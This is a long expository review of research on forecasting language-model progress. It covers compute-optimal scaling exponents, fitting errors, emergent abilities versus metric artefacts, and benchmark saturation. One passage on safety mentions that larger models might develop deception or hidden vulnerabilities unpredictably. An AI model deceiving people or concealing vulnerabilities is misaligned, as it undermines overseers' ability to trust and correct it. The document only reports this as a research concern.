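The most consequential error in the early scaling experiments was about how to divide a compute budget. A developer with more compute can train a larger model, train on more text, or do both. Researchers describe the best division with an exponent a. The best model size grows in proportion to compute raised to the power a, and the best amount of text grows in proportion to compute raised to the power 1 − a.

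In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues' raw measurements showed the best model size growing as compute to the power of 0.88. They adjusted the exponent to 0.73, their main result, because their batch size wasn't ideal. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues got about 0.5. With 100 times the compute, the best model would be about 58 times larger under the raw 2020 exponent, 29 times larger under the adjusted one, and 10 times larger under the 2022 one. Training data would grow by factors of 1.7, 3.5 and 10, respectively.

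Kaplan and colleagues concluded that developers should use most of any additional compute for larger models and stop training well before the loss levelled off. Developers largely did so. OpenAI trained the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, and the 530-billion-parameter MT-NLG was trained on only 270 billion. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model of about MT-NLG's size needed 11 trillion tokens and 60 times the compute of Gopher, and that a trillion-parameter model would make sense only with more than 200 times Gopher's compute. They warned that the race to train ever larger models was wasting compute that would have improved performance more if used elsewhere.

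Using the earlier advice's exponent of 0.73, a forecast that multiplied GPT-3's compute by 100 would have predicted a model with about 5 trillion parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues' estimates give about 500 billion parameters for the same compute, trained on about 10 trillion tokens of text. The choice of exponent also mattered to forecasts that started from a target model size, such as the biological-anchors forecast of 2020, because they depended on how much data such a model would require.

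The effect on capability forecasts was smaller. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that switching from the 2020 advice to the 2022 advice would reduce the compute developers needed by a factor of 1.75 for models on the scale of GPT-2, and by a factor of 4 for models on the scale of PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter model of 2022. If training compute grows fourfold a year, those savings are equivalent to between five months and a year of compute growth. A forecaster who assumed that developers would keep building oversized models would therefore have slightly underestimated how fast loss would fall and greatly overestimated how fast model size would grow.

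### Why the two studies disagreed

Kaplan and colleagues used one long cosine schedule for all their runs, so any model they evaluated partway through still had a high learning rate and a higher loss than a short run that had completed its own schedule. Hoffmann and colleagues argued that this made training on less data look worse than it was, and so contributed to the conclusion that model size should grow faster than data. Other researchers repeated this explanation for two years, but Hoffmann and colleagues had shown only that a mismatched schedule raises the loss, not that it changes the scaling exponent.

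Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested the explanation with over 900 training runs across 16 model sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters. They first imitated the 2020 set-up, then corrected one feature at a time. The table gives their results on OpenWebText2, a dataset similar to the one Kaplan and colleagues used, and converts each exponent into growth in model size.

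| Set-up | Exponent | Growth of the best model with 100 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the 2020 experiment | 0.864 | 53-fold |
| Also count the last layer's compute | 0.699 | 25-fold |
| Also shorten the warmup | 0.603 | 16-fold |
| Also match cosine decay to each run | 0.574 | 14-fold |
| Tune the optimizer for each size, without decay | 0.518 | 11-fold |

The largest change came from counting the compute used by the model's last layer, which turns its internal calculations into a probability for each possible token. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, this layer uses most of the compute in a very small model. Kaplan and colleagues left it out of their count. In Porian and colleagues' experiments, this omission understated the size of the smallest models by about 90 percent and the largest by about 10 percent. The largest model therefore appeared to be about 2,500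 times the size of the smallest, instead of 174 times. The omission also stretches the measured range of compute, and the two effects together push the exponent towards one.

Warmup caused the next largest change. The 3,000 warmup steps used 1.57 billion tokens regardless of model size. The best training length for a small model was often shorter than that, or only slightly longer, so small models had to train on extra text to finish warming up. This made small budgets appear to need a lot of data, so the best amount of data seemed to grow little as budgets rose, and most of the growth seemed to be in model size. Porian and colleagues instead set the number of warmup tokens equal to the number of parameters.

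Giving each run its own full cosine decay lowered the exponent by only 0.029, about 8 percent of the total change. The original decay ran over 131 billion tokens, but the best runs at these budgets never used more than 10 billion, by which point the learning rate had dropped by less than 1.5 percent. The models being compared therefore all had almost the same undecayed rate, which did little to favour one size over another.

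The last correction concerned the optimizer. In the 2020 set-up, each batch contained about half a million tokens, so the best small models trained for only a few hundred steps. Porian and colleagues chose the batch size, peak learning rate and one other optimizer setting separately for each model size, and went back to a constant learning rate. The exponent fell to 0.518, and to 0.497 on a second dataset, RefinedWeb.

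How much of the gap each correction explains depends partly on the order of the corrections. But the last experiment reached Hoffmann and colleagues' result without learning-rate decay, so decay is not necessary for it. Porian and colleagues' models were much smaller than the largest in the 2022 study, although their law predicted a model size within 15 percent of Chinchilla's at Chinchilla's compute.

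Learning-rate decay still lowered the loss substantially in the same experiments, and the benefit persisted as compute grew. Hoffmann and colleagues were right that one shouldn't compare an early checkpoint with a finished run, but such comparisons were not why the two studies gave different advice.

### A disagreement produced by counting

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, came to a similar conclusion largely by calculation. They started from the Chinchilla formula and asked what Kaplan and colleagues would have found in 2020 if it were true. The 2020 study did not count embedding parameters, which convert tokens into numbers the model can use and, in its models, also served as the last layer. Pearce and Song left these parameters out too, simulated 20 models in the 2020 study's size range, and fitted a power law to the results.

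The exponent came out at 0.74 with Hoffmann and colleagues' constants and 0.78 with a later set, both close to the published 0.73. The true relation between the two quantities was not a power law in this range, because the embeddings' share of parameters falls from most of a tiny model to almost none of a huge one, passing half at around 10 million non-embedding parameters. A straight line can fit a short stretch of such a curve well and still predict poorly for models a thousand times larger.

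They also trained five tiny models, of 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. Counting all parameters gave an exponent of 0.49, and leaving out embeddings gave 0.74. Hoffmann and colleagues had trained each model to several lengths, with a full learning-rate decay each time. Doing the same with the tiny models raised the exponent from 0.46 to 0.49, although the usual explanation predicted a fall.

Pearce and Song did not identify the warmup problem. Porian and colleagues argue that this is why Pearce and Song's reproduction of the 2020 exponent came out close to the adjusted 0.73 and not the raw 0.88. But the two accounts agree on the largest cause, and they agree that learning-rate decay contributed little.

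### Weak small models make scaling look steep

Porian and colleagues found that shorter warmup and better tuning could each lower the loss by up to 0.5 at small scales but made little difference at large ones. If researchers tune all their models badly, the loss rises most for the small ones, and the line fitted from small to large becomes too steep.

Suppose well-tuned models reach losses of 4.00, 3.60 and 3.24 as compute rises tenfold each time, a fall of 10 percent per step. If poor tuning adds 0.50 to the smallest model's loss, 0.20 to the middle one's and nothing to the largest one's, the measured losses are 4.50, 3.80 and 3.24, a fall of about 15 percent per step. Extrapolating over another hundredfold increase in compute gives a loss of 2.62 from the first set and 2.33 from the second, so the second forecast overstates the improvement even though all its measurements are correct.

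The 2020 loss curve avoided much of this error by luck. Porian and colleagues found that their reproduction of the original experiment and their fully tuned version gave almost the same curve of loss against compute. Poor tuning had raised the small models' loss, while leaving out the last layer had understated their compute, and the two errors nearly cancelled. Within the range of those experiments, a forecaster could have predicted loss fairly well from the 2020 curve, even though the model sizes recommended in 2020 were wrong.

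Poorly tuned baselines also inflate claims about better training methods. Wen and colleagues found that many papers had compared their new optimizer with a poorly tuned AdamW. For a model of 100 million parameters, changing only the learning rate in a widely copied GPT-3 recipe made training twice as fast, as much as many new optimizers had claimed. Against a well-tuned baseline, the best alternatives were 1.4 times as fast for the smallest models and only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion parameters. A forecast of algorithmic progress that adds up several claimed twofold speedups will be far too high.

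### When the fitting procedure fails

Researchers can fit the wrong curve even to good training runs. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Tamay Besiroglu and three colleagues at Epoch AI reconstructed 245 data points from the position and colour of each dot on a chart in the Hoffmann paper. They left out five outliers and fitted the paper's formula again.

Hoffmann and colleagues gave an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent of model size. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that an interval this narrow would require about 600,000 training runs, while the original study probably had fewer than 500. One of the study's lead authors later explained that their fitting program averaged the errors across runs instead of adding them up, which made the numbers so small that the program stopped before it found the best fit. It also stopped early each time they estimated the uncertainty, so the estimates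 barely varied and looked extremely precise. Rounding made the published formula even less accurate. Changing one exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 raised the data penalty by about 13 percent for a typical dataset.

Both fits predict almost the same loss for Chinchilla but disagree about how much room is left for improvement.

| | Published 2022 fit | Epoch AI refit |
|---|---|---|
| Loss floor | 1.69 | 1.82 |
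| Predicted loss for Chinchilla | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Part that scaling can still remove | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Extra compute needed to halve that part | about 90-fold | about 49-fold |
| Best number of tokens per parameter | about 70 | about 20 |

In the refit, loss approaches its minimum faster, but that minimum is higher. With a thousand times Chinchilla's compute, the published fit predicts a loss of 1.78 and the refit predicts 1.86. The refit is more credible because it agrees with the other two methods in the Hoffmann paper and with the 20 tokens per parameter that the researchers used for Chinchilla, although it relies on data read off a chart.

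One of those other methods is to train models of several sizes on the same compute budget, fit a parabola to their losses and take its lowest point as the best size. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, showed that this gives a biased answer even on perfect artificial data, unless model size and data have equal exponents. The true curve is steeper on one side than the other, so the parabola's lowest point is in the wrong place. The error grows when the sizes tested span a wide range or aren't centred on the best one.

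Czech and colleagues applied the method to published data from Meta's Llama 3 and found that it overestimated the best amount of training data by about 60 percent. At the scale of the largest Llama 3 model, this error would waste 6.5 percent of the compute, or about $1.4 million. If compute grows fourfold a year, this waste would delay progress by less than three weeks. Because loss changes slowly near the best model size, a large error in allocation can have a small effect on a forecast of when models will reach a given loss.

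*(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) examined 51 papers on scaling and found that 45 fitted a numerical law. Only 28 described how they fitted their curves, 19 provided analysis code, and 17 shared scores or checkpoints. Most did not meaningfully test their law.

Li and colleagues also made their own fits to three sets of training runs, changing one decision at a time. When they used only runs with at most 18 tokens per parameter, the estimated optimal ratio for large compute budgets was below 18. When they used only runs with at least 22, it was above 22. Removing the larger models or using one learning rate for all model sizes also changed the estimate substantially. Including checkpoints from the middle of training only sometimes made the fits more stable.

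In another test, the fitting program started from Hoffmann and colleagues' published constants and used the data Epoch AI had reconstructed. It returned almost exactly the published law, even though a wider search found a better fit. A replication that starts from the original constants may therefore reproduce them without providing much evidence that they are correct.

### Why a loss floor can look like a wall

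The refitted Chinchilla formula shows how much irreducible loss bends the line on a log-log plot. The table below assumes the developer increases model size and data together, using the formula's optimal exponents.

| Compute relative to Chinchilla | Predicted loss | Fall in total loss | Fall in removable loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000,000 | 3.66 | – | – |
| 1/10,000 | 2.63 | 28% | 56% |
| 1/100 | 2.17 | 17% | 56% |
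| 1 | 1.97 | 9% | 56% |
| 100 | 1.89 | 4% | 56% |

Each hundredfold increase in compute removes 56 percent of the remaining loss that scaling can remove, but someone who sees only the total loss will think that scaling has nearly stopped working. The same formula describes every row, and nothing has gone wrong with training. This kind of bend is one reason for caution about the late-2024 reports that pretraining had hit a wall, a view Raschka was still arguing against in November 2026.

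A forecaster with only small models would make the opposite error. A straight line through the first two rows predicts a loss of about 1.36 at Chinchilla's compute, well below the floor. This helps explain why Kaplan and colleagues saw a nearly perfect power law while Hoffmann and colleagues saw a curve. The 2020 study used smaller models and fitted a formula without a floor. Pearce and Song applied both of these choices, along with the 2020 study's method of counting parameters, to the Chinchilla formula and roughly recovered the 2020 slope.

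Subtracting the floor from the loss straightens the line only if the estimate of the floor is correct. If a researcher subtracts 1.69 when the true floor is 1.82, the remaining loss will level off and progress will appear to stall. Subtracting too high a floor will make progress appear to speed up. A range of floors fits the data from small models about equally well, so a bend in the corrected line may result from the choice of floor and be a poor guide to the next model's loss.

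### Predicting larger runs and new schedules

Porian and colleagues tested their curve on a larger run. They used their small models to choose the settings for a 901-million-parameter model, then trained it once with about 8 × 10^19 operations, which is still less than a thousandth of Chinchilla's compute. Its loss of 2.943 fell within the predicted trend, but the curves from their badly tuned experiments extrapolated poorly. Smooth, predictable loss may be a sign that researchers have tuned every model well.

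Developers often choose a large model's learning rate by finding the best rate for several small models and extending a straight line through those values on logarithmic axes. *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on models of 22 to 707 million parameters and found that the best rate curves upward at larger scales. A developer who relied on the straight line would therefore set the rate too low, and the large model would perform worse than it could. Anyone comparing it with the well-tuned small models would think that scaling was weakening and would forecast progress that is too slow. Badly tuned small models bias forecasts in the opposite direction.

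The standard formula can err in the same direction. *Configuration-to-Performance Scaling Law with Neural Ansatz* (2026) tries to predict loss from all of a run's settings. In its tests, a Chinchilla-style formula predicted too high a loss for the largest models, at about 1.07 billion parameters.

Some newer scaling laws include the learning-rate schedule, which the Chinchilla formula leaves out. The functional scaling law, for example, measures training time as the sum of the learning rates of all steps so far. By this measure, a cosine run a quarter of the way through its steps has covered nearly half of its total training time. This fits the river-valley picture, in which the model at that point has moved far downstream but still has a high loss because of noise.

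*Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) improved on this by measuring the size of each update relative to the size of the model's parameters. In tests with a 124-million-parameter model, the new measure reduced the typical error in predicting the loss of new runs from 0.024 to 0.013. Both errors are well below the gap between Gopher and Chinchilla, but the test model was far smaller than either.

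A power-law trend in loss can end even when the learning-rate schedule is known. *From Spectra to Joint Schedules in LLM Pre-training* (2026) uses a simplified mathematical model of training in which the power law comes from many patterns being learned at different speeds. If the number of slowly learned patterns is limited, the power law ends once they have been learned. The paper simplifies because in a real language model the schedule, the noise and the learning of patterns all change together, and their effects can't be separated from the loss curve alone.

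## Re-scored tests: sudden abilities that depend on the metric

A forecaster who predicts a model's loss correctly still has to work out what the model will be able to do. In 2022, "Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" reported dozens of abilities that seemed to appear suddenly as models grew and could not have been predicted from smaller models. A year later, "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" argued that many of these jumps came from how the tests were scored. That argument holds for a good number of cases, but later experiments found jumps that persist under smoother scoring.

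### The 2022 claim

The claim comes from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), whose logarithmic axes Gary Smith criticised. The paper counted an ability as absent in smaller models if those models scored no better than random guessing.

Most of the examples came from earlier work. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on three-digit addition and subtraction until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion. On MMLU, models trained with about 10^22 operations did no better than guessing, while models trained with 3 to 5 × 10^23 operations scored clearly above chance.

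A flat line can also mislead. Word in Context tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 scored at chance even at its largest size. Its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be to blame, and proposed training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without any such change. A forecaster who had taken GPT-3's score as a limit of the method would have predicted progress that was too slow.

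The size at which an ability appeared also varied between model families. On 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of over 200 tests, PaLM with 62 billion parameters scored above chance, while LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not. Wei and colleagues suggested that better data and architecture might explain this, and warned against treating any threshold as a fixed property of an ability.

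They also raised the scoring problem themselves, writing that giving credit only for an exact match might disguise gradual improvement as emergence. On six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss on the correct answer improved even among small models whose scores had not moved. They considered the scoring method an incomplete explanation, partly because jumps also appeared on multiple-choice tests, where the answer has no separate parts to get right.

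### How all-or-nothing scoring makes a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo turned this suspicion into a testable theory in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). Suppose a model gets each token of an answer right with probability p, and its errors are independent. It then gets a whole k-token answer right with probability p^k.

| Accuracy per token | All 10 tokens right | All 30 tokens right | Average number wrong out of 30 |
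|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 11% | 0.1% | 6.0 |
| 0.85 | 20% | 0.8% | 4.5 |
| 0.90 | 35% | 4% | 3.0 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 21% | 1.5 |

The number of wrong tokens falls by 1.5 from each row to the next. But the score for getting all 30 tokens right barely changes over the first step and rises 17 points over the last.

The same calculation works with the model's average loss on the tokens of the answer. Since p equals e^(−loss), the score is e^(−k × loss). For a 30-token answer, the score reaches 1 percent when the loss is about 0.15 and 50 percent when it is about 0.023. As loss declines smoothly, the score can therefore stay near zero for a long time before it climbs.

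Errors are not independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge. In a long addition, one wrong carry can spoil several digits. When errors cluster like this, perfect answers are more common than the formula predicts, so the formula is useful for showing the shape of the curve but unreliable for calculating an exact score.

### Small tests that report zero

A true score of 0.1 percent looks like zero on most tests. On a test of 100 questions that each require a perfect 30-token answer, a model that gets each token right 80 percent of the time has an 88 percent chance of scoring zero. For a model that gets 85 percent of tokens right, the chance is still 46 percent. With 10,000 questions, the first model would get about 12 right, enough to show that it has some ability.

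A score of zero on 100 questions is compatible with a true score of up to about 3 percent. If each answer is 30 tokens long and every token must be correct, that rules out only a per-token accuracy above about 0.89. A model that scores zero could already get six tokens in seven right, so the score doesn't show a complete lack of ability.

### Re-scoring GPT-3 and inventing jumps in vision

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their theory on four GPT-3 models, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. They asked each to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When they counted a four- or five-digit answer as correct only if every digit was right, accuracy rose sharply at the largest size. When they scored the same outputs by token edit distance (the number of tokens to add, delete or replace to correct the answer), the improvement was gradual.

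When the researchers generated more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance on exact answers, and accuracy fell with answer length at roughly the rate the formula predicts. Four model sizes are too few to rule out a small kink in the curve, but the scoring is enough to explain the jumps in arithmetic.

For most other models, Schaeffer and colleagues had access only to published results. In a hand-labelled list of jumps on BIG-Bench, over 92 percent appeared under two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy. That percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how many tasks use those metrics, because the most common metrics would account for most of the jumps anyway. LaMDA's outputs were available, which allowed a more direct test. Its jumps on several multiple-choice tasks disappeared when the researchers switched to the Brier score, which gives credit for assigning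 more probability to the right option.

They then created jumps on purpose in image models, where nobody had reported emergence. They trained small networks of different sizes to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks got larger. When the researchers instead counted the share of photographs reconstructed with an error below a chosen cutoff, the ability seemed to appear suddenly in the larger networks. They got a similar jump by requiring a network to classify several handwritten characters correctly in a row.

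These experiments show that a metric can make smooth progress look like a sudden jump, but researchers have to re-score a language model's own outputs to establish that a metric caused a particular jump in that model. Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that readers should not conclude from their paper that language models cannot have emergent abilities.

### A tipping point in loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) plotted test scores against pretraining loss instead of model size. They trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens and tested regular checkpoints on 12 benchmarks. For each benchmark, the checkpoints of all three models fell on the same curve.

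On eight benchmarks, scores rose from the start as loss fell. On the other four, all three models stayed at chance until their loss reached about 2.2, and then improved steadily. Those four were MMLU, C-Eval (a similar set of Chinese exams), and English and Chinese sets of mathematics word problems.

Du and colleagues re-scored the two exam benchmarks with continuous metrics, and the tipping point remained. The probability of the correct option stayed flat and then rose. They also showed why the Brier score's improvement before the tipping point is misleading, although it seems to support the mirage argument.

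The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the probabilities a model assigns and the correct values, which are 1 for the right option and 0 for the others, so lower is better. Suppose each of four options is correct equally often. A model that always puts 100 percent on option A averages 1.5, and one that always gives every option 25 percent gets 0.75. The second model scores much better, although neither model's answers depend on the question. In Du and colleagues' experiment, the score did not fall below 0.75 until the loss reached the tipping point.

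They suspect the same thing happened with LaMDA. Schaeffer and colleagues may have divided each Brier score by the number of options, which would fit the low values on their chart. If so, only the largest LaMDA model beat uninformed guessing, and the smooth improvement came mostly from smaller models learning to spread their guesses more evenly.

The evidence for the tipping point comes mainly from checkpoints of three long training runs. Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models, each with its own complete learning-rate schedule, but these stayed close to chance on all four benchmarks. The figure of 2.2 applies only to their training text and tokenizer. They also found that scores improve gradually after the bend in the curve, so a forecaster can extrapolate once a few models have passed it. Before then, a forecaster can't tell from a flat score how far away the bend is.

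### Two clusters across random seeds

Most scaling plots show one training run for each model size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of small models that differed only in size and random seed, which sets a model's starting parameters and the order of its training data. In one task, the models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40-digit numbers.

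At many sizes, some models handled the longer numbers well and others failed, with few in between. As size increased, the share of successful models grew gradually. A plot with one model per size could therefore look smooth or sudden depending on the seeds.

Suppose a successful model scores 90 percent and an unsuccessful one 5 percent, and the chance of success at four increasing sizes is 10, 30, 60 and 90 percent. The average score across many training runs rises steadily, from about 14 to 31, 56 and 82 percent. A researcher who trains one model at each size might easily get 5, 5, 90 and 90, and report an ability emerging at the third size. Another researcher using different random seeds could find it at the second.

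To check whether all-or-nothing scoring had produced the clusters, Zhao and colleagues replaced exact accuracy with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any single token of the answer, and still found two clusters. They also found a real threshold at a much smaller scale. Models with one layer never learned to add the longer numbers, however wide they were, and highly successful runs first appeared at three layers. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that also needs a minimum number of layers, and argues that no choice of metric can remove such a threshold.

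Training hundreds of large models would cost too much, so for MMLU the researchers instead took two of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, reset the last layers to random values with 80 different seeds, and trained them further on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. When a tenth of the mixture was MMLU, the half-billion-parameter models split into a group scoring near zero and a group at or above 25 percent, the score expected from guessing. The 1.5-billion-parameter models all scored about 25 percent or higher. The loss on MMLU also formed clusters, but the ordinary training loss did not.

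The group near zero had failed to learn the answer format, so we can infer little about knowledge or reasoning from this split. Zhao and colleagues think learning the format also causes the jumps on MMLU in other studies. That might explain part of the tipping point Du and colleagues found for exams, but not the one for word problems, which aren't multiple choice. We don't know whether frontier models trained from scratch would form clusters, because developers rarely train the same large model twice.

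Zhao and colleagues also credit Schaeffer and colleagues with the claim that 8 percent of BIG-Bench's most sudden tasks remain emergent. They appear to have misread the 92 percent figure, which counts only the metrics under which jumps appeared. It is still unknown how the other 8 percent would look under a smoother metric.

### Knowledge that arrives all at once

In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) produced jumps that they could explain. They invented 320,000 people, each with a birth date, birthplace, university, subject and employer, and mixed short biographies of them into ordinary web text. They trained models of 14 to 410 million parameters on the mixture and tested whether the models could recall the facts.

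Small models remembered almost nothing. Above a certain size, recall quickly rose past 60 percent, and that size was smaller when biographies made up more of the text. The share of biographies had a threshold too. Models with 410 million parameters recalled almost nothing when biographies made up 30 percent of the text or less, but about 80 percent of the facts when they made up 40 percent. Much longer training didn't help below the threshold. A 70-million-parameter model saw each biography about 3,000 times and still recalled almost none. The jumps also appeared in the loss on held-out biographies, so exact-match scoring did not cause them.

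Gu and colleagues explain this by comparing a model to someone packing a bag of limited size. The model lowers its total loss most by first learning whatever reduces loss most for the space it takes up. Common patterns in web text come first, and rare facts become worth storing only when the model has enough room or the facts appear often enough. They used this to derive a power law linking the critical share to model size, which fitted both the invented biographies and some real knowledge from Wikipedia.

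The jump was therefore both real and predictable, a combination that the 2022 definition ruled out. Predicting it required knowing exactly how often a uniform kind of fact occurred in the training data, which nobody knows for an ability such as writing a legal argument. Still, the experiment shows the risk of testing small models to see what large ones will learn, because models below the threshold show almost no sign of the coming jump.

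Total loss can remain smooth even when models gain individual skills suddenly. Schaeffer and colleagues discuss a hypothesis by Michaud and colleagues that language consists of many separate skills, which models learn one by one. If thousands of skills each appear abruptly at different model sizes, their combined effect on the loss is smooth.

### Why smooth loss does not give smooth multiple-choice scores

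*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) shares three authors with the mirage paper. It follows the calculation that turns a model's probabilities into a benchmark score and measures how closely the result of each step tracks training compute. The tests cover five model families and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks.

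To score a multiple-choice question, the evaluator starts with the probability the model gives to the correct answer out of everything it could write next. The evaluator then discards everything except the listed options and rescales their probabilities to add up to one. The model gets a point if the correct option has the highest probability.

On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the first quantity was strongly correlated with compute (above 0.75) for about 90 percent of the questions. After rescaling, only about 40 percent had a correlation that strong, and converting the result to right or wrong weakened the correlation further. The other benchmarks followed a similar pattern.

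Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict from the loss on the correct answer because they also depend on the probabilities a model gives the wrong options. Suppose a small model gives the correct option a probability of 0.02 and each of three wrong options 0.01, so it answers correctly. A larger model gives the correct option 0.04, one wrong option 0.05 and the other two 0.01 each. Its loss on the correct answer is 0.69 lower, a large improvement, but it gets the question wrong. To predict the score, a forecaster would also have to predict how much probability the model will give each wrong option on each question.

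Averaging over many questions doesn't cancel out these fluctuations. The Brier score doesn't remove them either, because it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. The 2023 paper recommended continuous metrics because they were probably better for forecasting, and the later work corrects part of that advice. A continuous score may hide a jump without making the next model's result predictable.

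### How often the fits hold

Some researchers skip these steps and fit a curve directly from loss to benchmark scores. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported such fits. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of the tasks (39 percent). On the rest, scores jumped, fell as models improved, rose and fell, fluctuated widely or showed no trend.

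The fits also depended on choices that seem minor. Lourie and colleagues used CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, to compare models trained on two web datasets, C4 and RedPajama. The dataset that seemed better at a given loss depended on whether they measured loss on web text or on computer code. In another comparison, a test of common sense had an irregular trend in one study and a clean trend in a second study, which differed in its answer choices and other settings.

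The 39 percent is a share of tasks in one set of experiments with fairly small models, not the chance that a forecast will succeed. Some apparent failures came from looking at too narrow a range of losses. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no visible trend in one study because the models' losses were too similar, but showed a clearer trend in another study with a wider range. Averages over dozens of benchmarks are also more regular than results on single tasks. A forecaster can therefore have good grounds for predicting that the next model will be better overall without being able to say reliably which tasks it will improve on.

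*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) concludes that well-chosen metrics reduce irregular scaling but don't eliminate it. It also highlights a 2025 finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models trained on the same data have similar abilities at the same loss, even if their size, architecture or tokenizer differs. The same-data condition matters for forecasts because developers change their data between model generations. These changes may be one reason why capability scores kept rising at a fixed loss in Ivanov's analysis of open-weight models.

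### When only a complete answer counts

Many users need the whole answer to be correct. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and a program with one bad line may not run. Someone who needs 30 correct steps in a row gets almost no benefit when reliability per step rises from 80 to 85 percent, because the chance of success is still below 1 percent. An increase from 95 to 99 percent raises that chance from 21 to 74 percent. For this user, the jump in the exact-match score reflects the change in usefulness better than the smooth measure does.

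The same is true of harmful uses. If an attack on a computer network takes 30 correct steps, the network's defenders care about the chance that all 30 succeed. They would still experience smooth progress in the attacker's per-step accuracy as a sudden change. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) treats the mirage argument as a claim about predictability and not as a reason to stop using all-or-nothing metrics, and that interpretation fits these cases.

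A smooth measure can give earlier warning of a jump in test scores. Suppose three generations of models reach per-token accuracies of 80, 85 and 90 percent. If every token must be correct, their scores on 30-token answers are 0.1, 0.8 and 4 percent, and a forecaster who extends those scores will probably expect a modest gain. Extending the per-token trend gives the next generation 95 percent accuracy and a score of 21 percent.

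Small errors in predicted per-token accuracy become large errors in the predicted score. If the next model's true per-token accuracy is 94 percent, its score will be 16 percent, but at 96 percent its score will be 29 percent. The predicted date is less sensitive, because with gains of five points per generation, an error of one point shifts it by only a fifth of a generation. Forecasters predicting when an ability will arrive can therefore tolerate an error that would be too large for predicting the exact score.

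The smooth measure can also make people expect too much too soon. A model that gets 85 percent of tokens right sounds nearly finished, but it produces fewer than one perfect 30-token answer in a hundred. However, a system that can check its work and retry failed steps may succeed far more often than the formula implies, so forecasters who ignore this ability will predict success too late.

### How both readings entered forecasts and policy

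Emergence quickly became a safety concern. Wei and colleagues listed deception, harmful content and hidden vulnerabilities among the risks that might emerge in larger models even if nobody trained for them. If abilities appear without warning, a developer cannot rely on tests of small models to show that a large one will be safe.

The 2023 paper left room for genuine emergence. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, reported a stronger view from lead author Rylan Schaeffer, that people could perhaps stop worrying about unpredictable emergent abilities. Quanta Magazine's 2024 coverage of the debate included scientists who thought the work had not fully dispelled the idea of emergence.

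The simpler account still appears in recent work. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) acknowledges that researchers disagree about emergence, but says that measures such as loss and token probability follow a smooth, predictable power law across scales. Gu and colleagues' biographies are an exception, because the loss jumped too. A safety team that expected every dangerous ability to develop gradually could miss one that appeared suddenly, or could see an exact-match score stay at zero and conclude that nothing was developing.

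In their June 2024 essay *AI scaling myths*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor used emergence to argue for caution about rapid progress. They pointed out that scaling laws predict only perplexity, while users care about emergent abilities, which follow no known law. Past gains from scale therefore did not guarantee future ones. They saw virtually no chance that scaling alone would lead to artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most human work.

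Their premise that no law guarantees the next ability has held up well. A year later, Lourie and colleagues confirmed that falling loss often fails to predict performance on a particular task. However, no law rules out the next ability either. This uncertainty is a reason to widen the range of possible dates in both directions, but the essay used it mainly to argue against continued progress.

The claim about scaling alone is also hard to test, because developers soon combined larger models with much more reinforcement learning. Anyone who took the essay as a forecast that AI progress in general was about to slow was wrong. Epoch AI's capabilities index had begun to climb faster about two months before the essay was published.

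## Benchmark records: what a flattening score means

No test score can exceed 100 percent, so a plot of the best score on a benchmark against date has to flatten eventually, even if models improve at a steady rate. The flattening alone therefore doesn't show that AI progress has slowed, though people often read it that way.

### Steady ability on a bounded scale

Most benchmarks have some easy questions, some very hard ones and many in between. A steadily improving model gains few extra questions at first, many in the middle and few at the end. The logistic formula describes this S-shaped curve:

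score = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

Ability and difficulty are on the same scale, and a model whose ability equals the test's difficulty scores 50 percent. Suppose the best model's ability starts two units below the test's difficulty and rises one unit a year.

| Year | Ability minus difficulty | Score | Gain over the year before (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 12% | – |
| 1 | −1 | 27% | 15 |
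| 2 | 0 | 50% | 23 |
| 3 | 1 | 73% | 23 |
| 4 | 2 | 88% | 15 |
| 5 | 3 | 95% | 7 |
| 6 | 4 | 98% | 3 |

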